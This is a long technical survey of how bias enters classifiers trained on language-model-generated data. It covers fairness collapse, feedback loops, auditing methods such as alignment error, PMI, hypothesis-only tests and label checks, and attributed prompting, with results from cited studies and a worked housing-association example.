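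*Data Feedback Loops*, an earlier theoretical paper, offers a reason why some models drift more than others. It found that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. For example, a model that turns a 70–30 split in its training data into 90–10, as can happen at a low temperature, passes a stronger skew to the next model, while one that reproduces the 70–30 split does not.

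### Fairness collapse

Researchers already knew that repeated training on generated text can damage a model, an effect called model collapse. Rare words, facts and styles disappear first, and the output drifts from what people write. Proskurina and colleagues asked whether bias grows before that damage is visible, an effect they named fairness collapse.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They used equal numbers of biographies for each of 28 professions but did not balance the genders within each profession. In each of the five rounds that followed, the model wrote a new set of biographies and was then trained on that set alone.

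The researchers produced the biographies in two ways. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so on average only about half of each text was synthetic. In the few-shot version, it wrote a new biography from three human examples in its prompt.

After each round, the model read human biographies and chose between the right profession and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. The researchers calculated the true positive rate gap for each profession and combined the 28 gaps into one score, as *What's in a Name?* does. They also tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and medicine, where guessing gets about 25% of answers right.

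The results below are for recursive training, in which each round continued training the model from the previous round. The human-only runs kept training on the original biographies, and round 0 is the model after its first pass through them.

| Round | Seeded: gap score | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap score | Few-shot: accuracy | Few-shot: MMLU | Human-only: gap score | Human-only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
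| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 80.05 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 78.76 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 78.87 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 77.84 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 76.53 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 71.66 | 24.63 | – | – |

In the seeded run, the gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38. In the human-only runs, it stayed between 11.3 and 13.2, so the increase came from the synthetic text rather than from repeated training on biographies alone.

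In the few-shot run, as in the Llama experiment, a smaller gap did not mean better results for either men or women. The score climbed to 18.82 in the second round and then fell almost to its starting point, but by the fifth round accuracy had dropped by more than eight points and the MMLU result was no better than guessing. A model that is losing the ability to tell professions apart can make similar mistakes about men and women, which narrows the gap between them.

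Some of the changes behind the seeded score were very large. By the fifth round, the model recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 20.5 points at the start. The alternative answer for attorneys was "paralegal", so the model was misclassifying many more female than male attorneys as paralegals. For nurses, the gap favoured women and grew from about 9 points to 43. Surgeons, whose alternative was "dentist", showed almost no gap at the end. A gap depends partly on which wrong answers are available, so a test that never offers "nurse" can't show whether a classifier mistakes female surgeons for nurses.

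### Did the bias come before the collapse?

Proskurina and colleagues say that bias grew before the usual signs of model collapse appeared. Part of their evidence is that perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, fell from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run while the gap score rose. However, they measured perplexity on each round's own training data. If the generated biographies were becoming more alike, they would also become easier to predict, so the drop is weak evidence that the model was not collapsing.

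MMLU scores are a better test of the claim, but they support it only in part. After one seeded round, the gap score had risen by 2.7 points and MMLU had fallen by only 0.2. But most of the increase came while MMLU was declining, including the largest jump, from 15.90 to 20.37, in the fourth round, after MMLU had already lost more than six points.

The decline in MMLU is also weak evidence that synthetic data in particular damages the model. The score fell to 34.57 even when the model trained only on human biographies, probably because it was forgetting other subjects as it specialised.

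The strongest support comes from a gentler, iterative version of the experiment, in which each round's model wrote the next dataset but training restarted each time from the same earlier model. With few-shot generation, the gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.66 by the fourth round, while accuracy on professions rose from 80.05% to 83.36% and the MMLU score fell by less than three points. Bias clearly grew while the model remained good at its task, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

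The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The paper gives one result for each setting and doesn't estimate how much a repeated run would differ. For some professions, the gap changed widely between rounds. In the seeded recursive run, the gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44, then down to 12. Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. On one set of paired sentences, the model's preference for the stereotypical version ended slightly below where it began, while a second benchmark showed bias doubling.

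*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that bias can be a separate problem from model collapse, in which the text degrades. The experiment studied political leanings in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to a summary of the same title by Holistic AI, the researchers' company, GPT-2 became more politically skewed with each round of training on its own output, especially towards the right. Three countermeasures failed to stop the skew from growing, even when they kept model collapse under control. Different groups of neurons appeared to be responsible for the two effects.

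### Feedback loops in image data

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) had already studied how models can amplify bias by training on each other's output, using images, in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They built chains in which each image generator learned from pictures made by the previous one, and they trained a separate classifier at every step, often with labels from the classifier before it. This setup is closer to the housing example than a language model that trains on its own text, although pictures of faces and digits are very different from repair requests.

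In the chains that used only synthetic images, classifiers soon stopped learning anything useful. With coloured digits, where colour stood in for a social group, this took about 5 or 15 generations, depending on the dataset. With photographs of faces, it took no more than five. In one collection of celebrity faces, the smaller gender group eventually disappeared from the generated images.

The larger group did not always take over. One chain of digits converged on a shape like an 8. Because 8 belonged to the favoured class, that class came to dominate, but the balance between the colours hardly changed. In another collection of faces, the images deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced. It was hard to predict from the original data which features would survive.

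Wyllie and colleagues also showed how easily a developer could miss the problem. When they scored each classifier against labels from the one before it, accuracy was close to 100% and the unfairness measure was close to zero, because each classifier had learned its predecessor's mistakes. When they scored the classifiers against the original data, both measures had become much worse.

Mixing in an equal number of real images slowed the decline considerably. The researchers also tried to balance each batch, with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and group as far as possible. They drew 25% more images than each batch needed (33% for one dataset), picked as many as they could from each combination and filled the remaining places at random.

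This selection reduced unfairness in three of the four datasets when only the labels passed from one classifier to the next. It did not help with the fourth, whose groups included seven races, because the generator produced too few adequate faces from six of them for selection to rebalance the data.

### Distance from an ordinary classifier

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to train a small classifier once on the output of plain class-conditional prompts and report gaps between groups. The bias inheritance study's experiment with a neutral prompt is the closest, but it trained the same model that generated the data.

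Because of that difference, a classifier could pick up more bias than the generator does, or less. A generator is already biased before it trains on its own output, so the experiments measure how much further its biases move. A small classifier that starts with weaker associations may have more to learn from the same biased texts. But a model that trains on its own output may also pick up traits by subliminal learning, which may not affect a classifier built on a different base model.

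Prompts that name identities also change the data in ways a plain prompt does not. If a researcher asks for equal numbers of men and women, neither is underrepresented, and any harm must come from how the texts describe them. With a plain prompt, the generator also determines how many of each appear, so results from one kind of dataset don't automatically apply to the other.

A direct test would not be difficult. For the nurse and surgeon classifier, a researcher could train the same small model once on 1,000 human biographies and once on 1,000 generated from plain prompts, then compare how often each version correctly classifies women and men in the same human test set. A third version, trained on generated biographies resampled to match the share of women in each profession in the human biographies, would help separate the effect of those shares from the effect of the wording. Repeating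 each version with fresh samples would show whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

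## Setting a target and auditing the generated dataset

A developer can find many skews before training anything by counting, comparing and reading the generated texts. Skew is measured against a target, so the developer first chooses the share each group should have, both overall and within each class.

### Choosing a target

One option is to give each group an equal share of the dataset. The classifier then gets as many examples of a small group as of a large one, and the developer needs no outside statistics. If the shares are also equal within every class, a direct marker of the group, such as a pronoun, no longer helps predict the label. However, some differences between groups are real and worth learning. For example, pre-eclampsia is a complication of pregnancy, so men should not make up half of the generated patients who have it.

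Population shares come from a census or a labour survey, so outsiders can check them. But the people who write to an organisation may differ from the population, and official figures can also be biased. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) note that doctors can mistake women's heart symptoms for a psychological problem. Hospital statistics may therefore undercount women with heart disease, and a dataset that matches those statistics would repeat the undercount.

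The developer can instead aim for the mix of texts that the classifier will process in use. Training on that mix tends to keep the total number of errors low. But a small group still gets few examples, and the developer needs a sample of real texts to estimate the mix.

The same dataset can meet one of these targets and miss the others. Suppose second-language writers are a fifth of the housing association's tenants but send a third of its requests, and the generator writes 20% of its messages in their voice. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, a study of image generators, measure the distance from a target by adding up squared differences. If pᵢ is group i's share of the output and qᵢ is its target share:

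alignment error = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

| Target | Second-language share wanted | Share generated | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Share of tenants | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Share of incoming requests | 33% | 20% | 0.036 |

Van der Linden and colleagues audited the worker profiles and found that White workers' share was about 31 percentage points below US labour statistics on average, while Hispanic workers' share was 17 points above and Asian workers' 12 points above. White workers were still the majority in most occupations, so their shortfall moved the profiles further from the labour statistics but closer to equal shares.

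Nizam and Davis ask the user to declare a target in advance, so that other people can check the output against it and dispute the choice. They do not try to settle which target is right. In their system, a language model looks up population figures for a prompt such as "a doctor". When no reliable figures exist, as for "a happy person", the system uses equal shares unless the user sets a different target.

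The target also has to use categories that an auditor can count in the generated data. Nizam and Davis put race and ethnicity labels in their prompts because official statistics use them, but a picture shows only skin tone, so they calculated the alignment error only for targets stated in skin tones. The housing association has a similar problem. It may know its tenants' first languages, but no tenant wrote the generated messages, so an auditor can judge only how much their wording resembles a second-language writer's.

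### Counting groups in each class

Older audits of medical cases are good examples of how to do the counting, although developers have since replaced the generators they tested. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 to describe patients with each of 18 diagnoses. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times per diagnosis, because they had calculated that 1,000 cases per diagnosis would be enough to detect a difference of seven percentage points from the true US figures.

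Of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 described with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which are about equally common in men and women, it described men much more often. Hispanic and Asian patients were underrepresented overall but overrepresented among hepatitis B and tuberculosis cases. A single count over all 18 diagnoses would have shown that there were too few of these patients, but not that GPT-4 stereotyped them by disease.

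Krieger and colleagues repeated the exercise for 15 conditions of the heart and circulation, with 15,000 cases each from GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o. Men made up 90% of GPT-4's heart-failure patients, compared with about half of real ones. GPT-4o came closer to the real figures, but it still generated too many men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 percentage points, and too many women in the other four, by an average of 17. Because these errors partly cancel, an auditor who averaged over all 15 conditions would find an excess of men of only about nine points, half the typical error.

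Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, found errors cancelling out in a similar way in language models' advice. They took real questions about jobs, education, money and health, wrote versions for a man and a woman, and compared how much information the answers contained. Within each subject, men and women did about equally well overall, but on most individual questions one of them got a substantially better answer. A developer whose classes contain distinct subtopics should therefore count within the subtopics too, as far as the number of texts allows.

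Newer audits add to the evidence that a skew need not follow the stereotype. In October 2026, Gadhia and colleagues reported that the base version of OLMo 3 assumed a higher share of women than in US labour statistics for nearly all of 84 occupations. It assumed a woman even in some occupations where most workers are men. Van der Linden and colleagues also found slightly too many women on average, but too many men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. The safest course is to audit the generator, prompt and sampling settings that will produce the real dataset, since figures for GPT-4 are weak evidence about a current model.

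### Comparing the counts with the target

Some of the gap between a count and its target is chance. If a group's true share of the generator's output is p, then about 95% of samples of n texts will show a share within this distance of p:

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a group with a true share of one third, the margin is about 4 percentage points in a sample of 500 messages and about 13 points in a sample of 50. A class with only 50 messages could miss its target by ten points by chance alone. The formula assumes that the generator wrote each message separately. If it wrote them as one long list, the messages depend on each other, and the margin can be wider or narrower.

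The alignment error is useful for comparing whole datasets, but it barely increases when a small group disappears. If a group with a target share of 2% is missing, its own term adds only 0.0004 to the total. Dividing each group's share by its target avoids the problem, because a missing group's ratio is zero.

### Which words go with which group

Counts can match the target and still hide an association skew. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, helps to find one. It compares how often two words appear in the same text with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

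PMI(w₁, w₂) = log₂ [ p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) × p(w₂)) ]

Here p(w) is the fraction of texts that contain the word w, and p(w₁, w₂) is the fraction that contain both words. Suppose that out of 1,000 generated repair requests, 200 contain "retired", 100 contain "sorry" and 60 contain both. If the words were unrelated, about 20 requests would contain both (0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000). The actual number is three times as high, so the PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the words appear together less often than they would if they were unrelated.

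PMI overstates the associations of rare words. If "stairlift" appears in only three messages and all three also contain "retired", the PMI is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, which is higher than the figure for "sorry". Auditors usually set a minimum count and add a significance test to address this.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) applied PMI to a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The best-known human-written dataset for the task is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (2015). To build it, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write, for each one, a sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

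Proebsting and Poliak gave almost the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b, using a third of the captions from the human training set. This produced 133,629 training pairs per model, in which only the hypotheses were synthetic. The generated hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same caption, which suggests that the models were not reproducing the original dataset.

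In GPT-4's sentences, the words most strongly associated with "woman" included "ballgown", "oven" and "baking", while those for "man" included "shaving", "mowing" and "tuxedo". Llama linked women with tea and socialising and men with football and video games. The human dataset had much the same pattern, with makeup, knitting and yoga for women and wrestling, poker and cars for men. One exception was "scientist", which was among the words most typical of the true sentences that Llama and Mistral wrote when the caption mentioned a woman.

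For race and age, the PMI lists were mostly uninformative, with words such as "is" and "the" near the top, possibly because the models mentioned race far less often than the crowd workers did. An auditor can't measure how a generator portrays a group it rarely mentions, so a weak association may only reflect a representation skew.

### Training on part of the input

To look for annotation artefacts, a developer can train a model on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to work out the label, such as the hypothesis in natural language inference. Nobody can tell whether "two women are outdoors" is true without knowing what the caption describes, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, which gets about a third of the answers right.

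Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT, a small language model, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 72% accuracy on the human dataset and between 86% and 96% on the three generated ones. A word-counting model that used only ten words passed 60% on every generated dataset, but on the human dataset it barely improved on always giving the most common label.

The reason is that the generators reused a few formulas. Given a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, a crowd worker wrote a false sentence that put them in a living room, while GPT-4 wrote one that had them swimming in a pool. "Swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, or more than once for every five of the set's roughly 44,500 false sentences. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. True sentences tended to be vague, with words such as "person", "outdoors" and "activity",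 and sentences that might be true added friends, fun or a purpose. Some of the words that revealed a sentence's label, including "someone" and "catch" in Llama's sentences, came from the example in the prompt.

The human dataset was a flawed standard, since 72% is already far above chance. It also shared many shortcuts with GPT-4's dataset. A BERT model trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on the crowd workers' own. GPT-4 seems to have used the same tricks people use to write false sentences, but more predictably.

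Part of the repetition may come from the experiment's setup. The crowd workers could ask questions and had instructions not to reuse the same sentence. The models handled each caption separately, with no record of their earlier output. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt, so different wording might have produced more or less repetition.

The test also works for single texts. The developer of the repair classifier could train a small model to predict "urgent" or "routine" from the first five words of each message. With equal classes, guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the model reached 85%, the openings would contain strong cues to the label. Real tenants may also begin an urgent message with "Help", so the developer should run the same test on human messages and focus mainly on the difference in accuracy. Predicting the writer's group instead of the label, as *Bias in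 Bios* did with gender, can detect identity in text that looks neutral.

### Reading a sample by hand

All these tests check for patterns the developer has already thought of. Reading a large enough sample of the texts can reveal others. A pattern that occurs in 2% of the texts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of about 150. The developer should draw some texts from every combination of group and class, because a purely random sample may contain almost none from the rare combinations.

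In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied race and gender in résumés written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They had it write ten résumés for each of 32 names and two anonymous candidates, then coded them all by hand. Women's résumés showed about 16 months less work experience than men's. Of the résumés with Hispanic names, 65% listed Spanish. Fifteen of the 80 with Asian names included study or work in Asia, although the prompt described a candidate in the United States and the researchers had picked names unlikely to suggest an immigrant.

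The most striking patterns were in education and work history, not names. Every résumé listed a bachelor's degree and nothing higher, with a graduation date between 2010 and 2022. No candidate had ever worked in health care, manufacturing, transport or farming. A classifier trained on these résumés would have had no examples of nurses, electricians without a degree or people near retirement, even if the names had been perfectly balanced.

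Reading the résumés also helped Armstrong and colleagues explain why many had gaps of about nine months. Most of the gaps fell between internships, and they were no more common for women, so they probably did not represent maternity leave.

In fiction, stereotypes may appear in the plot, where word counts can miss them. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 2 in August 2024 with prompts for descriptions and stories about people from seven groups. To find typical words, they divided a word's frequency in texts about one group by its frequency overall (PMI is the logarithm of this ratio). They also counted words that suggest warmth or competence, and found fairly subtle differences. The stories were much more stereotyped, and often defined lesbian, bisexual and nonbinary characters by hardship. In one,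 villagers condemned a bisexual character as a threat to their morals.

Refusals can also leave gaps in the dataset that reading the generated texts won't reveal. In Ostrow and Lopez's pilot runs, Gemini refused about a third of the prompts, so they switched off its safety settings. A developer who discards refusals could lose most of the texts about one group, so the audit should record how many prompts the generator refused for each group.

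### Checking the labels

In the last part of the audit, people label a sample of the texts without seeing the existing labels, and the developer compares the two sets of labels. The developer should calculate a separate error rate for each group of writers. Suppose staff at the housing association check 200 messages and find 14 wrong labels, a rate of 7%. If 9 of the errors are among 180 messages from first-language writers and 5 are among 20 from second-language writers, the rates are 5% and 25%. The higher figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 messages, so it would be better to check 100 from each group.

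Error rates can differ just as much by class. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human dataset's. They agreed with the label on every sentence GPT-4 wrote as false, but on only 84% of those it wrote as true. For Mistral's true sentences, agreement fell to 70%. They had also tried a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, but dropped it because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. A label check can't replace the test on part of the input. GPT-4's labels were as accurate as the human ones, but they could be predicted from the hypotheses alone far more often.

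Rare classes are a particular weak point when a language model labels texts that people wrote. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025), two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, labelled four datasets. The researchers then trained the classifier RoBERTa on the labels and tested it against human ones. On film reviews, where the two classes are equally common, the Qwen labels worked almost as well as human labels. On two datasets with uneven classes, one of political manifestos and one of hateful and offensive tweets, they did much worse:

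| Labels used for training | Manifestos: accuracy | Manifestos: macro F1 | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 83.6 | 79.4 | 91.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 66.0 | 41.9 | 86.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.5 | 60.6 | 83.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 7B, with human labels for texts on which its answers varied | 81.6 | 78.0 | 89.2 | 74.1 |

Macro F1, which counts every class equally, fell further than accuracy in every case where Qwen's labels were used alone. Lu and Smith went through the errors by hand and found that both Qwen and the RoBERTa classifier trained on its labels did consistently badly on the rare classes. The larger Qwen model was not reliably better than the smaller one and did worse on the tweets, though its results there varied a lot from run to run.

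As with the apologetic tenants, more labels from the same model would not solve this. Lu and Smith split the classifier's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + average KL(P_S ‖ P̂)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. P is the true probabilities of the labels given a text, P_S is the labelling model's, and P̂ is the trained classifier's. Extra training data brings the classifier closer to the labelling model, which shrinks the second part but does not change the first, the distance between the labelling model and the truth.

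The last row of the table suggests which texts people should label. Lu and Smith asked Qwen for several labels per text, changing the examples in the prompt each time, and substituted human labels where the answers disagreed. This recovered most of the loss but required several labelling runs. Replacing the labels for which Qwen's probabilities were most uncertain worked less well. As Lu and Smith acknowledge, stronger labelling models should make fewer of these errors, but a developer can only confirm that by checking the rare classes.

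On matters of opinion, there may be no single right label to check against. In early 2024, Das and colleagues compared labels from five language models with those of individual human annotators on subjects such as offensiveness and sentiment. Of the five models, ChatGPT agreed with the majority of annotators most often and with the minority least often. Where people disagreed, it often gave the same answer every time, and it marked as very offensive many posts that people had found harmless. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the models' labels favoured the majority view even more and sometimes lost the minority view completely. A developer can detect this by keeping several human labels per text instead of only the most common one.

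### From skewed texts to unfair decisions

A developer cannot tell from a skew in the generated texts how unfair the classifier will be. Armstrong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score résumés that were identical except for the name. The scores differed little between groups, and the résumés GPT-3.5 wrote were far more stereotyped than its scores. A classifier may also rely only partly on the shortcuts in its training data. Proebsting and Poliak cite earlier work in which inference models that could have scored well without the premise still used it, and they leave open how much the artefacts they found would harm a classifier trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs.

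The medical audits have the same gap. Zack and colleagues warn against training other models on simulated patients as skewed as GPT-4's, but they did not train one. A developer who finds that 97% of the generated sarcoidosis patients are Black has a good reason to change the prompt. But only a test on real records can measure how many patients a classifier would misdiagnose because of that skew, since the number depends on what else is in their records and how much weight the classifier gives to race.

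## Varying the attributes named in the prompt

If an audit finds almost no news stories set in Africa, a developer who wants a sixth of the stories set there can name Africa in one prompt out of six. Such attributed prompts are the best-known prompting remedy for narrow synthetic data. The method dates from 2023, when Yu and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

### Building the prompts

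Yu and colleagues generated training data for four classification tasks: sorting *New York Times* stories into 26 topics, Amazon reviews into 23 kinds of product, Reddit posts into 45 forums, and Stack Exchange questions into 50 technical categories.

The researchers first asked ChatGPT which features would make news stories on one topic differ from each other. It listed seven, including the sources quoted and the use of images, and they kept four: subtopic, place, writing style and length. They then asked ChatGPT for possible values, such as ten subtopics for each topic, and selected the good ones. They used six continents for place and two ranges for length, 30 to 80 words and 100 to 150 words.

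Any length or continent can be combined with any topic, but a subtopic suggested for one topic may fit another just as well. For "economy", ChatGPT suggested the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which could equally be "international business". A story on that subtopic would give the classifier a training example with a doubtful label. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT name the five topics most similar to each topic and check every subtopic against them. They dropped any subtopic that also fitted one of the five.

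For each story, a program then picked one value at random from each list and put it into the prompt. One prompt for the "federal budget" topic might ask for a short piece of investigative journalism about defence spending, set in North America. The number of possible prompts per topic is:

10 subtopics × 6 places × 5 styles × 2 lengths = 600

The dataset had only about 346 stories per topic, so random draws would use fewer than half of these combinations. Each continent would still get about 58 stories per topic.

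The other datasets had 400 to 1,000 combinations per class. The Amazon prompts named a brand, a product and how satisfied the reviewer was, while the Stack Exchange prompts named a problem and a level of expertise. None of the attributes was a demographic group.

ChatGPT's lists needed the human selection. Its list of health product brands included Merck twice. Its list of resources for a Reddit forum called "buddy_crossing" included a coding course and a book about addiction, apparently inferred from the forum's name.

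The lists can also reflect the generator's bias. Of the eight baseball subtopics, three concern the American major and minor leagues and only one covers leagues in other countries. Drawing evenly from a skewed list reproduces the skew, so a developer should check the values for bias before generating texts.

### An even spread of places

Attributed prompts spread the news stories roughly evenly over the six continents, whereas class-conditional prompts put 68.01% in North America and 0.69% in Africa. The researchers read 100 of the attributed stories and found that ChatGPT had set 96 of them on the requested continent.

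The two percentages for class-conditional prompts are a classifier's estimates, because nobody read all 9,000 stories. Yu and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise a story's location from its text, using the attributed stories labelled with the continent in each prompt, and ran it on the other two datasets. This is slightly circular, since the classifier learned what an African story looks like from stories ChatGPT wrote when prompted for Africa.

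To check the classifier, the researchers labelled 100 stories from each dataset by hand. Its labels matched theirs for 96% of the human stories and 95% of the attributed ones, but for only 82% of the class-conditional ones, many of which had no clear location. The classifier had to assign even those stories to one of six continents, so the figure of 68.01% is approximate. The skew itself is not in doubt, because the hand-labelled sample was also heavily tilted towards North America.

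The human-written stories had a similar tilt, as one would expect from a New York newspaper. The even spread therefore suits a developer who wants equal shares, but not one who wants to match the newspaper. Attributed prompts can serve either goal, because the developer can sample North America two-thirds of the time instead of one-sixth.

Drawing the continent separately from the topic also gives every topic the same mix of places, so a place name alone is no longer evidence for any topic. This removes accidental associations such as the one in the tennis stories, where class-conditional prompts produced more stories from Oceania than from North America, while the newspaper had far more from North America. It also removes real associations that a classifier could use, but a developer can keep those by setting different proportions for each class.

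Some combinations of attributes make little sense. One of the attributed stories printed in the paper reports from Tokyo on cuts in the "federal budget", although Japan is not a federation.

### The effect on accuracy

Yu and colleagues trained the same small model, BERT, on each dataset and tested it on human-written texts. The table gives the percentage of these texts that BERT classified correctly, with ChatGPT's own accuracy in the last column.

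| Task | Class-conditional prompts | Attributed, without the subtopic filter | Attributed prompts | Human data | ChatGPT sorting the texts itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 75.47 | 80.40 | 81.30 | 83.80 | 74.16 |
| Amazon | 57.34 | 61.67 | 66.08 | 82.23 | 59.55 |
| Reddit | 53.48 | 61.22 | 63.33 | 84.22 | 67.00 |
| Stack Exchange | 42.88 | 45.90 | 48.99 | 67.56 | 44.70 |

(For Amazon, Reddit and Stack Exchange, the filter applied to class-specific attributes such as products and problems.)

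Attributed prompts raised accuracy by about 6 to 10 percentage points. This closed most of the gap with human data on news, but a gap of 21 points remained on Reddit. Attributed prompts cost slightly more per text but matched the class-conditional results with 5% of the spending.

Adding the attributed stories to the human training set raised accuracy on news from 83.80% to 87.47%. On Amazon reviews, adding the attributed texts raised accuracy by 1.72 points, while adding the class-conditional ones lowered it slightly.

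A separate experiment suggests that the variety itself helps. When the researchers fixed one attribute at a single value, such as one continent for every story, and let the others vary, accuracy usually fell. They then combined the best single value of each attribute into one prompt, which worked clearly worse than choosing values at random. A developer is therefore better off varying style and length than looking for one ideal value of each.

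The gains were less consistent on tasks with few classes, which are closer to the housing association's problem. Accuracy rose from 79.38% to 83.64% on short sentences from film reviews, but only from 85.64% to 85.92% on full-length reviews.

### What stayed narrow

Attributed prompts led the generator to write about more places, but increased its vocabulary only slightly. The human-written news stories contained 70,800 different words, those generated from class-conditional prompts 20,600, and those generated from attributed prompts 21,400.

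Generated stories on the same topic also remained more alike than human-written ones. Yu and colleagues scored how similar pairs of texts were in meaning, with 1 for identical. The average score within a topic was 0.568 for class-conditional stories, 0.474 for attributed stories and 0.358 for human-written stories.

The average similarity between stories on different topics rose from 0.101 to 0.159, probably because the stories now shared the same places and styles. This may have helped the classifier, which could no longer rely on setting or style and had to use the topic itself.

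The study's main limitation for fairness is that it measured overall accuracy and the spread of attributes, not differences in error between groups of people. It also didn't compare the news classifier's accuracy on stories from different continents. Training on more African stories should make the classifier more accurate on real ones, but the published results don't show whether it did.

### Why unnamed features stay skewed

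An attributed prompt leaves everything it doesn't mention to the generator. Let *a* be the attribute value in the prompt, q(a) the share of prompts in which the developer uses it, and *h* a feature the prompt leaves open, such as an older writer. Within a class y, the share of texts with that feature is:

P(h | y) = Σₐ q(a) × P(h | y, a)

The developer chooses q(a), but the generator determines P(h | y, a). Suppose the housing association's developer finds that 90% of the generated requests come from flats, and names the building type in the prompt so that half come from houses. The prompt doesn't mention age, and the generator makes the writer an older tenant in these shares of requests:

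| Class | Requests from flats | Requests from houses | Overall, with 90% flats | Overall, with 50% flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 5% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| Routine | 40% | 60% | 42% | 50% |

Before the change, signs of an older writer favoured "routine" by 42 to 6, or 7 to 1. Afterwards, they favoured it by 5 to 1. The skew shrank a little because the generator happened to link age with houses, but with other numbers the skew could have grown.

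No mix of flats and houses can raise older tenants' share of the urgent requests to 20%, because the overall share is a weighted average of 5% and 15%. To reach 20%, the developer would have to mention age in the prompt, which would make it a persona prompt.

A drawback of naming more attributes is that each combination gets fewer texts. If a fifth of the prompts specify an older tenant, half specify a house and a third specify a second-language writer, only about 17 out of 500 urgent messages will come from older second-language writers in houses.

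Balancing the labels of an attribute named in the prompt does not necessarily remove the biases related to it. Van der Linden and colleagues note that generated text still associates gender with occupation when the demographic labels are balanced. Proxies for gender, such as mentions of children, can still be associated with occupation.

### When a value becomes a cliché

When the prompt names a value, the generator still has to fill in the details, and it may fill them in the same way every time. "Africa", for example, covers more than 50 countries. About 1,500 of the attributed news stories would be set there, but if most of them dealt with the same few themes, the classifier would still learn little about African news. The location audit counted only where stories were set, so it did not measure how they portrayed those places.

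There is evidence that this happens with groups of people. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the diversity of model output, distinguishes between leaving some groups out and reducing others to stereotypes. It cites a finding that generated text about minority identities is more predictable than other generated text. An attributed prompt can fix the omission but make the stereotyping more common, because the dataset will have many more texts about the group.

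If the developer adds "the writer speaks English as a second language" to a third of the prompts in each class, the generator might have nearly all these writers leave out "the" and apologise for their English. The training data would then contain few examples resembling the writing of real tenants who speak English as a second language but write it fluently or make different mistakes.

The cliché can also correlate with the label. If 80% of the routine messages from second-language writers contain an apology but only 30% of the urgent ones do, an apology is evidence for "routine" among these writers, even though the developer gave both classes the same share of them.

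More specific values should help, for example a city instead of a continent, or the writer's first language instead of just "second language". Developers should also store the chosen values with each text. They can then read a sample of texts for each value and count which words appear with that value in each class, without guessing the writer's group from the text.

### Asking for several texts at once

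A generator that writes twenty texts in one response can take the earlier ones into account when writing the later ones, which it can't do across separate requests. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, tested how much this helps a classifier.

Their texts were software requirements, short statements of what a program must do. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 500 requirements for each label, either one or twenty per prompt. Both sets of prompts already varied attributes such as the industry and the person making the request. The researchers then trained BERT on the generated requirements and tested it on human-written ones.

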